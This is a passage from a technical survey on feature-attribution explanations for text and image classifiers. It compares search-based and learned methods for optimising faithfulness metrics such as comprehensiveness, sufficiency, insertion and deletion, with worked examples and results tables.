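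These metrics depend only on how an explanation orders the words by importance, so a text of $d$ words has at most $d!$ different scores. Trying every order is still impractical, because 19 words, the average sentence length in Zhou and Shah's test, can be ordered in about $1.2 \times 10^{17}$ ways.

The metrics are also additive, meaning that each is a sum with one term per step, and the term for step $k$ depends only on the top $k$ words. This is easiest to see for comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, where the score of the intact text cancels:

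$$\kappa - \sigma = \frac{1}{d+1}\sum_{k=0}^{d}\big(s(x_{+k}) - s(x_{-k})\big)$$

An unfinished ranking already has a partial score, so a search can discard bad rankings early. Beam search with beam size $B$ tries every word in first place and keeps the $B$ best. It then tries every remaining word in second place after each of those, again keeps the $B$ best, and continues until the rankings are complete.

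For short texts, the best ranking can also be found exactly. Each term depends on which words are in the top $k$ but not on their order, so it is enough to run the model once on each of the $2^d$ combinations of the text's $d$ words. That takes 524,288 runs for 19 words, which is feasible with a small model, but more than $10^{15}$ for 50 words.

Zhou and Shah suggest simulated annealing for metrics that depend only on how the words are ranked but aren't additive. This method makes random changes to a complete ranking. Infidelity depends on the attribution values instead, and because it is an average squared error, an ordinary regression finds the values that minimize it.

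### Beam search on three words

In the three-word review (G for "great", S for "superb", F for "film"), a beam of one makes only two real choices:

| Place | Word tried | Score with only the top words | Score without them | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | G | 0.88 | 0.94 | −0.06 |
| 1 | S | 0.86 | 0.93 | −0.07 |
| 1 | F | 0.50 | 0.90 | −0.40 |
| 2, after G | S | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 2, after G | F | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.07 |

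It picks G, then S, then F. The terms for the empty and the full ranking are −0.45 and 0.45, which cancel. The result is (−0.06 + 0.40) / 4 = 0.085, the best of the six orders. Occlusion's order gets −0.085.

The search succeeds here because the target includes sufficiency. With comprehensiveness alone, a beam of one makes the same mistake as occlusion. Removing F lowers the score by 0.05, more than removing S (0.02) or G (0.01), so F is ranked first, and the final comprehensiveness is 0.1475 although 0.23 was possible. A beam of two fixes this because it keeps S as well as F, and removing G after S lowers the score by 0.45.

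Edin and colleagues needed a much larger beam for one news dataset than for the others, perhaps for a similar reason. They suspect that the news models rely on groups of words that have to be removed together, though they didn't test this. They choose a beam size by doubling it until the result hasn't changed for two rounds in a row.

### Results on film reviews

Zhou and Shah ran beam search with a beam of 100 on a RoBERTa sentiment model, using sentences from the film reviews in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST). They removed words by deleting them. The search optimised only the difference between comprehensiveness and sufficiency, so the last four columns are metrics it did not aim for:

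| Method | Compre-hensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower) | Difference (higher) | Top-word flip (higher) | Fraction to flip (lower) | Deletion rank correlation (higher) | Insertion rank correlation (higher) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.740 | 0.020 | 0.720 | 25.0% | 25.2% | 0.438 | 0.423 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 0.649 | 25.5% | 28.1% | 0.527 | 0.342 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 | 0.578 | 23.0% | 36.1% | 0.369 | 0.458 |
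| Integrated gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 | 0.481 | 16.9% | 39.6% | 0.369 | 0.468 |
| Occlusion | 0.509 | 0.040 | 0.469 | 26.4% | 40.6% | 1.000 | 0.396 |
| Gradient | 0.327 | 0.108 | 0.218 | 10.5% | 54.5% | 0.162 | 0.521 |
| Random | 0.218 | 0.212 | 0.006 | 3.4% | 72.3% | 0.004 | 0.599 |

The search was fast enough for sentences of this length. With a beam width of one, it took 0.38 seconds per sentence and reached a difference of 0.697, better than LIME, which took 4.75 seconds. A width of 100 took 4.37 seconds, but most of the improvement came from widening the beam from one to ten.

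Beam search also came first on the fraction to flip, and was close behind occlusion and LIME on the top-word flip. On insertion rank correlation, the random ranking beat every method, including beam search. In a mostly positive review that calls the plot boring, a good ranking puts "boring" at the bottom. "Boring" is therefore added back first, and the score for "positive" falls before it rises, but the metric is highest when the score rises steadily. Zhou and Shah conclude that the metric is flawed, which seems right.

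Another concern is that the search might find words that matter only in a few unusual fragments of the sentence. To test this, Zhou and Shah added random noise to each word's rank and scored the new rankings. If the good scores had depended on a few exact fragments, the noise should have made them much worse. Beam search lost slightly more than the other methods on comprehensiveness and the fraction to flip, but its scores on both were still the best when the noise had a standard deviation of 4, enough to swap two neighbouring words 43% of the time.

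This is decent evidence that the result doesn't depend on one precise order. But the model is still given sentence fragments when the scrambled rankings are tested, so this can't rule out that a word looks important because the model reacts oddly to most fragments that contain it. Zhou and Shah also compared the attributions with people's ratings of how positive each word is, and beam search agreed with the ratings better than every method except LIME. This agreement counts in favour of beam search only if the model relies on the same sentiment words as people do.

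### What a solved metric can tell you

Searching for the explanation that scores best on a metric turns the metric into an attribution method. Any attribution method can also be turned into a metric on which it comes first, such as closeness to its own scores. Zhou and Shah call this a duality between definitions and evaluations. Coming first on a metric is therefore evidence for a method only if the metric has been justified on other grounds. Tests with planted words are different because the evaluator knows which words were planted, and this information isn't given to the method.

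Beam search also produces only an order, without magnitudes. In the three-word review, G, S and F get the evenly spaced values 3, 2 and 1, even though swapping G and S would lower the combined score by only 0.0025 and swapping S and F would lower it by 0.0825. The raw values have no signs either, so Zhou and Shah shift them all by a constant chosen to match the signs of the occlusion scores as well as possible.

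They reply that popular metrics rarely use the values and that many toolkits show only the top words. This defence is fair for a list of keywords but not for a heatmap, where readers will take a darker colour to mean a bigger effect.

### Searching for sets on a fixed budget

If people will see only the top $k$ words, there is no need to rank the rest. Hase and colleagues search for the best set of words of a given size. They keep 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words to measure sufficiency, and remove the same shares to measure comprehensiveness. They then average each metric over the four sizes. They search separately for each size, so the best 10% need not contain the best 5%.

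The number of possible sets grows quickly. A passage of 120 words, about the average for the yes/no questions in BoolQ, has 3.7 billion sets of six. Hase and colleagues therefore gave every method about 1,000 passes through the model, counting forward and backward passes together, and compared these searches:

- Random search draws sets of the right size and keeps the best one.
- Gradient search gives each word an adjustable probability of being in the set and improves the probabilities by gradient descent.
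- Taylor search uses the gradient to estimate which swap of two words would help most.
- Ordered search spends 250 passes on LIME, then tries sets in order of their total LIME score.
- Parallel local search starts from ten random sets. At each step it swaps a word in the set for one outside it, skips sets it has already tried, and moves only if the score improves. Each of the ten runs gets 100 passes.

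All the searches hid words with the attention mask. The results below are in percentage points, for BERT models trained on both masked and ordinary inputs. The task in Evidence Inference is to identify what a clinical trial report found, and MultiRC has questions about longer passages.

| Method | BoolQ sufficiency (lower is better) | BoolQ compre-hensiveness (higher) | Evidence Inference sufficiency (lower) | Evidence Inference compre-hensiveness (higher) | MultiRC sufficiency (lower) | MultiRC compre-hensiveness (higher) |
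|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel local search | −3.5 | 47.8 | −20.3 | 38.7 | −9.8 | 27.0 |
| Ordered search | −2.6 | 34.4 | −14.3 | 31.1 | −5.5 | 24.4 |
| Random search | −2.5 | 31.6 | −12.7 | 26.5 | −6.0 | 22.2 |
| LIME | −1.6 | 36.3 | −14.9 | 34.0 | −5.9 | 28.6 |
| Gradient search | 1.7 | 17.7 | −7.6 | 18.1 | −0.7 | 11.4 |
| Taylor search | 2.3 | 26.7 | −3.3 | 26.7 | 1.4 | 20.2 |
| Anchors | 6.1 | 15.5 | 3.0 | 13.9 | 3.3 | 14.6 |
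| Integrated gradients | 9.1 | 12.2 | −3.0 | 20.9 | 4.7 | 11.8 |

Parallel local search was the only method that consistently beat random search. Across five datasets, each tested with ordinary models and with models trained on masked inputs, it had the best sufficiency in all ten comparisons and the best comprehensiveness in nine.

More surprisingly, random search beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of the ten comparisons, by as much as 21.5 points, though LIME beat it on comprehensiveness in seven. Part of the reason is that some of the texts are short. An SNLI input has about 24 words, so there are only 276 possible sets of two, and 1,000 random draws will find nearly all of them. Random search also uses the metric to choose its set, and LIME doesn't. Its success is therefore little evidence that random sets are good explanations, but it does show that beating a random ranking is an easy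 test. A new method presented as having good sufficiency should also beat the best of 1,000 random sets.

Hase and colleagues could try every set of words in each of the 500 shortest SST-2 sentences. For ordinary BERT models, the best possible comprehensiveness was 56.29. Parallel local search reached 56.28, random search 56.11 and LIME 52.42.

The budget favours search in one respect, because the searches get 1,000 passes for each of the four set sizes, while LIME uses 1,000 in total to produce a ranking that covers all four. Hase and colleagues repeated the comparison with 250 passes per size. Search methods then beat LIME in 15 of 24 comparisons and lost in 8, and LIME tended to win on comprehensiveness for the longer texts. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, LIME scored 33.9 with ordinary models and parallel local search scored 25.8.

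### When the best-scoring set is a poor explanation

Hase and colleagues discuss an objection from De Cao and colleagues, who trained a model to decide whether a sequence contains more 8s than 1s. A search for the smallest set of digits that preserves the answer "more 8s" returns a single 8, which does not show that the model counts all the 8s and 1s.

They answer that if you dislike the optimal solution, the problem is the objective, not the search. This is correct, but it is a large concession, because a set with excellent sufficiency would have been enough for the prediction but can be much smaller than what the model used. Comprehensiveness does better in this example because you have to remove many of the 8s to change the answer.

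Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, prove that finding the smallest sufficient set is intractable for neural networks in general. When the other features are replaced with fixed values, no efficient method can even guarantee a set within a factor of nearly $n$ of the smallest, where $n$ is the number of features, unless P = NP. In the worst case, a search could return most of a 100-word text when one word would have been enough. The SST-2 results suggest that short sentences are much easier, but a beam search may still miss the smallest set, so its output should not be described that way.

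### Anchors

The searches so far look for a good score. Anchors, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2018, looks for a set of words that comes with a stated guarantee: while these words stay in place, the prediction will almost always stay the same. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2025), in *MAnchors*, set out the definition. Let $D$ be a distribution over altered versions $z$ of the text, and let $g$ be the predicted class. A set of words $A$ has

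$$\text{precision}(A) = \Pr_{z \sim D}\big[g(z) = g(x) \mid A \subseteq z\big], \qquad \text{coverage}(A) = \Pr_{z \sim D}\big[A \subseteq z\big]$$

where $A \subseteq z$ means that $z$ still contains those words. The method looks for the set with the highest coverage among those whose precision is at least $\tau$, usually 0.95, with probability at least $1-\delta$. It works as follows:

1. Start with no words fixed.
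2. Form candidates by adding each remaining word in turn.
3. Sample altered texts to estimate each candidate's precision. A bandit algorithm decides how many samples are needed.
4. If any candidate reaches $\tau$, return the one with the highest coverage. Otherwise keep the most precise candidate and go back to step 2.

Suppose $D$ removes each word of the three-word review with probability ½. With no word fixed, the prediction stays the same in six of the eight combinations, or 75%, if a tie counts as a change. With "great" fixed, it always stays the same, so the precision is 1 and the coverage is ½. Fixing "superb" instead gives the same values. Fixing both would halve the coverage without raising the precision, so Anchors returns only one of them. An anchor is therefore one sufficient reason for a prediction among possibly many.

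This difference in aims helps explain the poor results for Anchors in the table above. Anchors tests whether the predicted class stays the same when the words outside the explanation are randomly changed, while sufficiency measures the model's confidence when those words are removed.

The guarantee depends on $\delta$, so reports of anchors should include it. Yu and colleagues give a value of 0.6, which by their own definition requires a confidence of only 40%. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves that if the model could be a decision tree of any depth, an anchor with precision below 1 rules out nothing about the model's predictions on any finite list of other inputs, because those inputs could all be among the exceptions. The anchor becomes informative if its precision is exactly 1 or the trees have limited depth. This is again a worst case, and an anchor's precision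 still measures how often the prediction stays the same on average, but only for the altered texts in $D$.

### Guarantees for realistic inputs

In use, the model will not be given texts with random gaps. *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* (Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck, 2021) replaces $D$ with a model of the data. Its target measure is the same-decision probability (SDP), which is the probability that the classifier would make the same decision if only the chosen features were known and the rest took realistic values. Computing SDP exactly is too hard, so the search maximises the expected prediction (EP), the average class score over those realistic values. EP can be computed exactly and efficiently for some kinds of classifier.

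EP also gives a lower bound on SDP. If $T$ is the score needed for a positive decision and $U$ is the highest score possible with the chosen features fixed, then

$$\text{SDP} > \frac{\text{EP} - T}{U - T}$$

Inputs that get a negative decision contribute less than $T$ each to the average, and the others contribute at most $U$ each, so a high average requires many positive decisions. In the three-word review, if the other two words are equally likely to be present or absent, fixing "great" gives an EP of 0.915. With $T$ = 0.5 and $U$ = 0.95, the SDP must therefore be above 0.92, and its actual value is 1.

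A beam search builds each set by adding one feature at a time, up to a limit. When two sets have the same EP, the search ranks the one more common in the data higher, which also avoids unnecessary features.

Wang and colleagues compared their method with Anchors on a classifier that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 5s. They set the target precision for Anchors to 0.95, but when the rest of the image was filled with realistic pixel values, the prediction stayed the same only 66% of the time. Their own method's pixel sets of the same size reached 86%, and its ten-pixel sets reached 99%. On a census table with 11 features, Anchors reached 98% with two features on average, and their method did about as well. So an anchor's stated precision can be very wrong for realistic inputs, but it isn't always.

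They also found that, on the census table, guaranteeing the decision for every possible value of the other features took 4.3 features on average, while two were enough for 95%. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) pursues the strict guarantee for neural networks, for all changes within some limit. Its verifier sorts features into those that provably can't change the prediction, those for which it finds a change that does, and those it can't decide about.

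None of this transfers easily to text. Wang and colleagues used decision forests and a special data model that makes the averages tractable. For a transformer, an evaluator could have a language model fill in the missing words and estimate the SDP by sampling, but would lose the exact calculation and the bound that depends on it.

### Larger models, and when search is worth its cost

Most of these experiments used BERT-sized models. Yu and colleagues ran Anchors on Llama 3 8B, a larger model from 2024, as it classified film reviews. Each explanation took 513 seconds on average, so explaining 1,000 reviews would take about six days.

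Reusing earlier work cut the time to 59 seconds. The program stores an unfinished anchor from each search, with a precision of about 0.8. For a new review, it finds the most similar earlier one, replaces the stored words with their closest equivalents ("best" might become "nice"), and adds words until the precision reaches 0.95. This needed 87% fewer samples, but the anchors grew from 4.3 to 5.4 words and coverage fell from 0.10 to 0.09. With Gemma-2-2B, a smaller language model, the time fell from 270 to 59 seconds on SST-2 and from 259 to 89 on news articles.

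Search methods for generated text also require a lot of computation. *JoPA* (2024) looks for the combination of prompt words that most affects a model's answer, using gradients to guide a random search. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) describes several ways to reduce the computation, including scoring whole phrases or sentences instead of words and, more recently, choosing more carefully which altered inputs to try.

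Bassan and colleagues avoid the search by training a classifier to output a sufficient set along with its prediction. The training penalises sets that are large or that fail to preserve the prediction. Producing an explanation then takes little computation, but the method cannot explain an existing model.

For an existing model, the choice of search method depends largely on the length of the text. Beam search on the combined score needs roughly $B \cdot d^2$ model runs, where $B$ is the beam width and $d$ is the number of words. With a beam width of five, that is 2,000 runs for a 20-word sentence, 50,000 for 100 words and 1.25 million for 500. Parallel local search uses a fixed number of model runs. On clinical-trial reports of nearly 500 words each, it took at most about 36 seconds per text and set size, compared with 18 for LIME and 0.3 for the plain gradient.

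For single sentences, there is little reason not to use beam search if you care about comprehensiveness and sufficiency. For longer texts, parallel local search is the better choice when the reader will see a fixed number of words, and beam search over sentences is an option when the reader doesn't need word-level detail. Zhou and Shah argue that most explanations are used for debugging and auditing, where a wait of several seconds is acceptable. LIME remains reasonable for explaining many long texts at several set sizes. Even then, it is worth running a search on a small sample to see how far LIME's scores are from the best known.

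## Searching for image regions and learning to rank pixels

A 20-word sentence has about a million subsets of words, but a photo of 224 by 224 pixels has $2^{50{,}176}$ subsets of pixels. Even beam search with a beam width of one would take about 2.5 billion model runs to rank the pixels. An unrestricted search also usually finds unnatural patterns that work like adversarial attacks, as Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019) point out in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*. Such patterns reveal little about how the network classifies ordinary photos.

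Searching over regions instead of single pixels helps with both problems. Some researchers divide the photo into a coarse grid or into superpixels. Others keep the full resolution but allow only smooth masks, which can't pick out scattered pixels.

### Minimal sufficient explanations

Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, use a grid of 7 by 7 patches and look for small sets of patches that are enough for the prediction by themselves. If $s(N)$ is the class probability when only the patches in $N$ are visible, then $N$ is a minimal sufficient explanation if

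$$s(N) \ge 0.9\,s(x) \quad \text{and} \quad s(N') < 0.9\,s(x) \ \text{ for every smaller set } N' \subset N$$

"Minimal" means that every patch in the set is needed, not that the set is the smallest possible. The same photo can have one minimal sufficient explanation with three patches and another with twelve. In the three-word review, the threshold is 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. "Great" alone scores 0.88 and "superb" alone scores 0.86, so each of these two words is a minimal sufficient explanation.

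A grid of 49 patches has about 8 billion sets of ten, so Shitole and colleagues use a beam search guided by an ordinary heatmap:

1. Average the heatmap over each patch, and start with the $w$ highest-scoring patches as $w$ separate sets.
2. Extend each set in 15 ways, by adding each of the 15 highest-scoring patches it doesn't yet contain.
3. Run the network on every extended set, with the other patches black, and keep the $w$ sets with the highest class probability.
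4. Repeat the second and third steps until the sets reach 90% of the original probability.

With $w$ = 15, reaching ten patches takes about 2,000 runs of the network. The final sets need a separate check for superfluous patches, because an early patch can become unnecessary once others are added.

Shitole and colleagues ran the search on the 50,000 photos in ImageNet's validation set, using VGG, a convolutional network from 2014. Ten patches, a fifth of the image, or fewer were enough for about 80% of the photos. Grad-CAM's top ten patches were enough for only about 50%. The search had an advantage because it tests its sets against the same threshold that decides whether a photo counts as explained, and Grad-CAM doesn't. Still, for about 30% of the photos, some set of ten patches was enough but Grad-CAM's top ten weren't.

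These percentages depend on the replacement value. When the researchers blurred the other patches instead of blacking them out, a small set of patches was enough in more of the photos. They suspect that black patches create false edges that lower the network's confidence. Blur may also leave some evidence visible outside the chosen set.

### How many explanations a photo has

The same photo can have several minimal sufficient explanations, which are sets of patches in different places. With the widest beam, Shitole and colleagues report an average of about two sets per photo if the sets may not overlap, and between four and five if two sets may share one patch. But their breakdown, in which 79% of photos have only one set in the first case and 59% in the second, is inconsistent with their table of averages, which gives two and three as the most common numbers. Even in the breakdown, nearly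 a fifth of the photos have at least two sets with no patch in common.

The number also depends on the network. Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022), in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, ran a similar search on 5,000 ImageNet photos and 13 networks. They also removed patches from each set one at a time and counted the subsets that kept at least half of the original probability. Six of the networks show the pattern:

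| Network | Type | Sets per photo | Patches per set | Subsets that keep half the probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | convolutional | 6.9 | 7.2 | 330 |
| ResNet50 | convolutional | 6.8 | 7.3 | 297 |
| ConvNeXt-T | newer convolutional | 10.3 | 6.1 | 5,360 |
| Swin-T | transformer | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7,268 |
| DeiT-S | transformer | 9.0 | 7.7 | 2,408 |
| DeiT-S, distilled | transformer taught by a convolutional network | 10.2 | 5.8 | 468 |

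Many of these sets probably share patches, since nine separate sets of eight patches wouldn't fit on a grid of 49. The last column varies the most. Swin-T's confidence falls gradually as patches are removed, while VGG19's tends to drop after a few removals. Jiang and colleagues attribute this mainly to how the networks rescale their internal activations, and less to whether they use convolution or attention.

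*Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (Rathore and Tadepalli, 2025) runs the search on superpixels, which follow object edges better than a grid does. In its example, a photo of a bee-eater has three minimal sufficient explanations. The method then labels each superpixel as a part of the bird, such as its head or wing, and summarises a whole class as a short list of combinations of parts that are enough to recognise it.

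### What a single heatmap leaves out

A heatmap gives each region one score, so it can't express that either of two combinations would be enough. Suppose a network recognises a bird from two patches on its head (1 and 2) or from two patches on its wing (3 and 4), but from no other pair. The class score is 1 if at least one complete pair is visible and 0 otherwise. Averaged over the four steps, two possible rankings score as follows:

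| Ranking | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 1, 3, 2, 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Insertion favours rankings that complete one pair before starting the other, while deletion favours rankings that break both pairs as soon as possible. The top two patches of the second ranking include only one from each pair, which isn't enough for the prediction. The top two patches of the first ranking are enough, but they don't show that the wing would also have been enough.

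Shitole and colleagues therefore show up to three different sets in a diagram, with the class probability after each removal of a patch. They tested it on 60 engineering students, who saw two partly covered versions of a photo and said which one the network would classify more confidently. Students got an average of 8.6 out of 10 questions right with the diagram and 5.3 with Grad-CAM; guessing would give 5. The questions suited the diagram, since it displays the network's probabilities for partly covered photos. Another group, which saw only the sufficient sets, scored significantly lower than students with the full diagram, so showing what happens after removals seems to matter.

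### Optimising a smooth mask

Fong and colleagues search at full resolution by gradient descent. They fix the share $a$ of the photo that stays visible and look for the mask $m$ that gives the highest class score:

$$m_a = \underset{m \in \mathcal{M},\ \text{area}(m) = a}{\arg\max}\ s(m \otimes x)$$

Here $m \otimes x$ is the photo with everything outside the mask blurred, $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of sufficiently smooth masks, and the score is a logit. The method repeats this for six areas from 5% to 80% and selects the smallest area whose score matches that of the full photo. The resulting mask is called an extremal perturbation. An earlier method by Fong and Vedaldi combined the class score, the mask's size and its roughness in one formula, so the result depended on the weight given to each. Fixing the area removes the need to choose those weights.

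To control the area, the method sorts the mask's values and compares them with those of a perfect mask. For four pixels and an area of one half, the target is (0, 0, 1, 1). A mask with values 0.2, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8 becomes (0.1, 0.2, 0.8, 0.9) after sorting, and its penalty is the sum of the squared differences, 0.10. The penalty's weight is high enough that the final mask has almost exactly the right area and consists mostly of zeros and ones. Each mask takes 1,600 gradient steps, so the six areas take 9,600 per photo.

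In their examples, the 5% masks show the most distinctive parts, such as a banjo's fretboard or an elephant's tusk, and larger masks add the rest of the object. They also report that for 98.45% of ImageNet photos, the class score never fell as the area grew towards the chosen size. This test was easy to pass because it compared only the areas smaller than the chosen one. A photo whose chosen area was 5% or 10% passed automatically, because it had at most one smaller area and so nothing to compare.

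In theory, an extremal perturbation also guarantees that no smaller smooth mask would do as well, but gradient descent can't ensure this in practice because it can get stuck on a mask that is only better than similar masks. It also returns only one mask per area, so it would report the bird's head or its wing but not both.

### Searching by causal responsibility

In *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2026) define an explanation as a minimal set of pixels that keeps the same top class when a masking value replaces all other pixels. This is looser than requiring the set to keep 90% of the probability, because a set qualifies even if the probability drops from 0.9 to 0.2, as long as no other class scores higher. They prove that checking whether a given set is minimal is co-NP-complete, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP.

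Their tool, ReX, approximates the answer. It ranks pixels by responsibility, which is 1 divided by the size of the smallest explanation that contains the pixel:

1. Divide the photo at random into four rectangles and run the network on every combination of them.
2. Give each rectangle a responsibility based on which combinations keep the original class.
3. Take the smallest combination that works and divide its rectangles into four again. While refining one rectangle, leave the others in that combination visible.
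4. Stop when a rectangle has fewer than ten pixels or all four parts have the same responsibility.
5. Repeat from 20 random starting divisions and average the results into a map.
6. Starting from a fully masked photo, restore pixels in order of responsibility until the network predicts the original class.

The last step is greedy and doesn't go back to remove superfluous pixels, so the result is sufficient but not necessarily minimal.

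The paper's pseudocode for the second step does not match its definition. If the network needs two rectangles together, the definition and the paper's worked example give each a responsibility of ½. The pseudocode gives each 1, because it counts how many other rectangles have to be masked before a given one becomes essential. If either rectangle alone would be enough, the definition gives each 1 and the pseudocode gives each ½. Anyone who reimplements ReX has to choose between the two rules.

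To compare methods, Chockler and colleagues applied the same greedy extraction to each method's ranking and measured how much of the photo it needed. On ImageNet photos, the averages were:

| Method | ResNet50 | ConvNeXt | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 3.3% | 2.9% | 16.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 4.9% | 3.4% | 62.8% |
| LIME | 6.5% | 4.9% | 22.5% |
| RISE | 10.3% | 6.2% | 33.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 40.6% | 34.1% | 47.1% |

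ReX took about six seconds per photo, including the extraction. It produced the smallest explanations on all three networks, although LIME had a better insertion score on the transformer (0.73 against 0.69). Very small explanations need to be interpreted with some caution, because 3% of a photo on a masked background is far from anything in the training data.

ReX's deletion scores were mediocre, but Chockler and colleagues argue that this isn't a fault. They found four separate explanations in a photo of a starfish, and the class score stays high until deletion has broken all four. The example with the bird's head and wing supports their argument, since a ranking that puts one complete pair first has the worse deletion score. But the number of explanations in a photo can't account for differences between methods on the same photos. With ResNet50, GradientSHAP, a gradient-based approximation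 of SHAP, had a better average deletion score than ReX (0.10 compared with 0.34). Some rankings therefore break the prediction much sooner, either because they hit every explanation early or because deleting scattered pixels disrupts the network.

### Ra-NEM

All these searches start again for every photo. The alternative is to train a second network once to rank the pixels of any photo. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) does this with Ra-NEM, a small network that takes the classifier's internal activations as input and scores every pixel. Ra-NEM's training maximises the insertion score and leaves the classifier unchanged.

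Calculating the full insertion curve would take 50,176 runs per photo. Møller and colleagues instead pick six random values of $k$ for each photo and keep only the top $k$ pixels each time. On average, this gives the same result as the full curve.

The top-$k$ selection also has no useful gradient for training, because raising a pixel's score slightly usually leaves the same pixels in the top $k$. The method therefore adds random noise from a Gumbel distribution to every score before selecting the top $k$. This is equivalent to drawing $k$ pixels without replacement, with chances proportional to $e^{\phi_i}$. If three pixels have scores of 2, 1 and 0 and $k$ is 1, the selection keeps them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. To calculate the gradient, the program then treats the all-or-nothing mask as a smooth function of each pixel's distance from the cut-off.

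Møller and colleagues trained Ra-NEM on 10,000 ImageNet photos, which took between 12 and 16 minutes per classifier, and tested it on 1,000 others. The scores are insertion minus deletion, so higher is better:

| Method | ResNet50 | ConvNeXt | VGG16 | Vision transformer | Average seconds per photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ra-NEM | 0.607 | 0.468 | 0.395 | 0.506 | 0.004 |
| RISE | 0.568 | 0.253 | 0.532 | 0.336 | 12.8 |
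| Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM | 0.484 | 0.321 | 0.502 | 0.254 | 0.013 |
| Smooth mask (Fong and colleagues) | 0.436 | 0.251 | 0.474 | 0.384 | 4.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.397 | 0.332 | 0.313 | 0.456 | 0.09 |

Ra-NEM had the best score on three classifiers but came fifth of nine methods on VGG16. Møller and colleagues suggest that it sometimes focuses on the wrong area because it predicts a ranking without testing it on the photo at hand. But it does this for all four classifiers, so that doesn't explain why it did worse on VGG16. The smooth mask was at a disadvantage in this comparison because a single mask covering 10% of the photo doesn't rank the pixels within it.

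The paper also states that the insertion score equals 1 minus the deletion score if both use the same replacement value. This equality depends on an unusual definition of deletion, which removes the least important pixels first and subtracts the class score from 1, and it doesn't hold for the standard deletion score, as the bird example shows. Ra-NEM's training therefore optimises only insertion, with black, blur or noise as the replacement.

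In practice, optimising insertion still helped with removal. On ResNet50, removing the top 17% of pixels in Ra-NEM's ranking was enough on average to change the predicted class, compared with 24% for RISE and 31% for integrated gradients.

### Learn to Rank

Several methods had already optimised insertion or deletion curves directly when Møller and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, none had. Zhou and Shah's beam search optimised the equivalent scores for text in 2022. Metric-Driven Attributions (MDA), published by Walker, Jha and Ewetz in 2025, searches for the best order of patches in each photo. Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) had already trained a network on both curves together in *Learn to Rank*.

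Their method replaces sorting with an approximation that has a gradient:

1. The explainer outputs a score for every pixel, and the program averages the scores within each cell of a grid. The grid's size varies at random between 7 by 7 and 28 by 28, so that the explainer can't adapt to one particular grid.
2. The program compares each cell's score with a target value for each rank. The closer the two are, the more strongly the cell belongs at that rank. Gumbel noise makes training try different orders.
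3. It rescales the rows and columns of the resulting table in turn, 30 times, so that each adds up to about 1. This is the Sinkhorn algorithm.
4. It adds up the first $k$ ranks to get a soft top-k mask. If one cell belongs 80% to the first rank and another 20%, the top-1 mask covers 80% of the first cell and 20% of the second.
5. It runs the classifier on the masked photos for 16 values of $k$, then adjusts the explainer to lower the deletion score and raise the insertion score.

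The explainer can also take a few more training steps on the photo it is explaining. Schinagl and colleagues tested it with and without these extra steps on a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, using all 50,000 ImageNet validation photos. The scores below are averages over black, mean colour and blur. The TIS method runs the transformer on many subsets of a photo's patches.

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher) | Difference (higher) | Seconds per photo |
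|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learn to Rank, single pass | 0.138 | 0.611 | 0.473 | 0.016 |
| Learn to Rank, three extra steps | 0.121 | 0.649 | 0.527 | 0.547 |
| TIS | 0.142 | 0.638 | 0.496 | 1.167 |
| MDA | 0.156 | 0.611 | 0.456 | 13.645 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.186 | 0.554 | 0.369 | 0.251 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.286 | 0.498 | 0.212 | 0.014 |

The single pass was fast but did not beat TIS overall, and the method came first only with the three extra steps. On MDA's own test, which uses 5,000 photos that the classifier is confident about, the single pass scored highest at 0.716, followed by MDA at 0.624 and TIS at 0.565. The order of TIS and MDA thus depends on the photos and the replacement values. The single pass also scored slightly better than TIS on ROAD, which fills gaps from neighbouring pixels (0.555 against 0.543). This result is better evidence than the table above, because the training did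 not target ROAD.

Training took about 4.5 hours on four graphics processors. Schinagl and colleagues calculate that, including training, the single pass takes less total time than MDA after about 1,200 photos and less than TIS after about 14,000. They count elapsed hours, and counting each processor's time separately would roughly quadruple these numbers, to about 4,800 and 56,000.

A trained explainer can also become outdated. Schinagl and colleagues added a white circle to every training photo of sunglasses and trained the classifier further, until it recognised all the sunglasses photos with a circle. In a single pass, the explainer trained on the original classifier still highlighted the usual features of sunglasses. Its map shifted to the circle only after extra steps with the new classifier. Developers who update a classifier need to retrain or refine its explainer too, because the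 old one can produce plausible maps that miss what the classifier now relies on.

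## Detecting scores that do not reflect the original prediction

An insertion curve records only the network's output. A masked photo is an out-of-distribution input, so the network may predict "dog" because of a texture that the mask created, and the insertion score still rises. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (Zhang and McMillan, 2025) calls this pathway rerouting, in which a masked photo regains the original prediction through internal features that did not originally support it.

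### Optimising the whole insertion curve

To see what the insertion score rewards, Zhang and McMillan maximise it directly with ensemble quantile optimisation (EQO). Fong and colleagues' smooth masks are separate for each area, but EQO's masks are nested, so together they rank all the pixels:

1. Find a mask that keeps 10% of the photo and gives the class the highest possible logit. Mask values run from 0 (replaced) to 1 (kept).
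2. Extend it to masks that keep 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. Each mask can add to the previous one but not take anything away.
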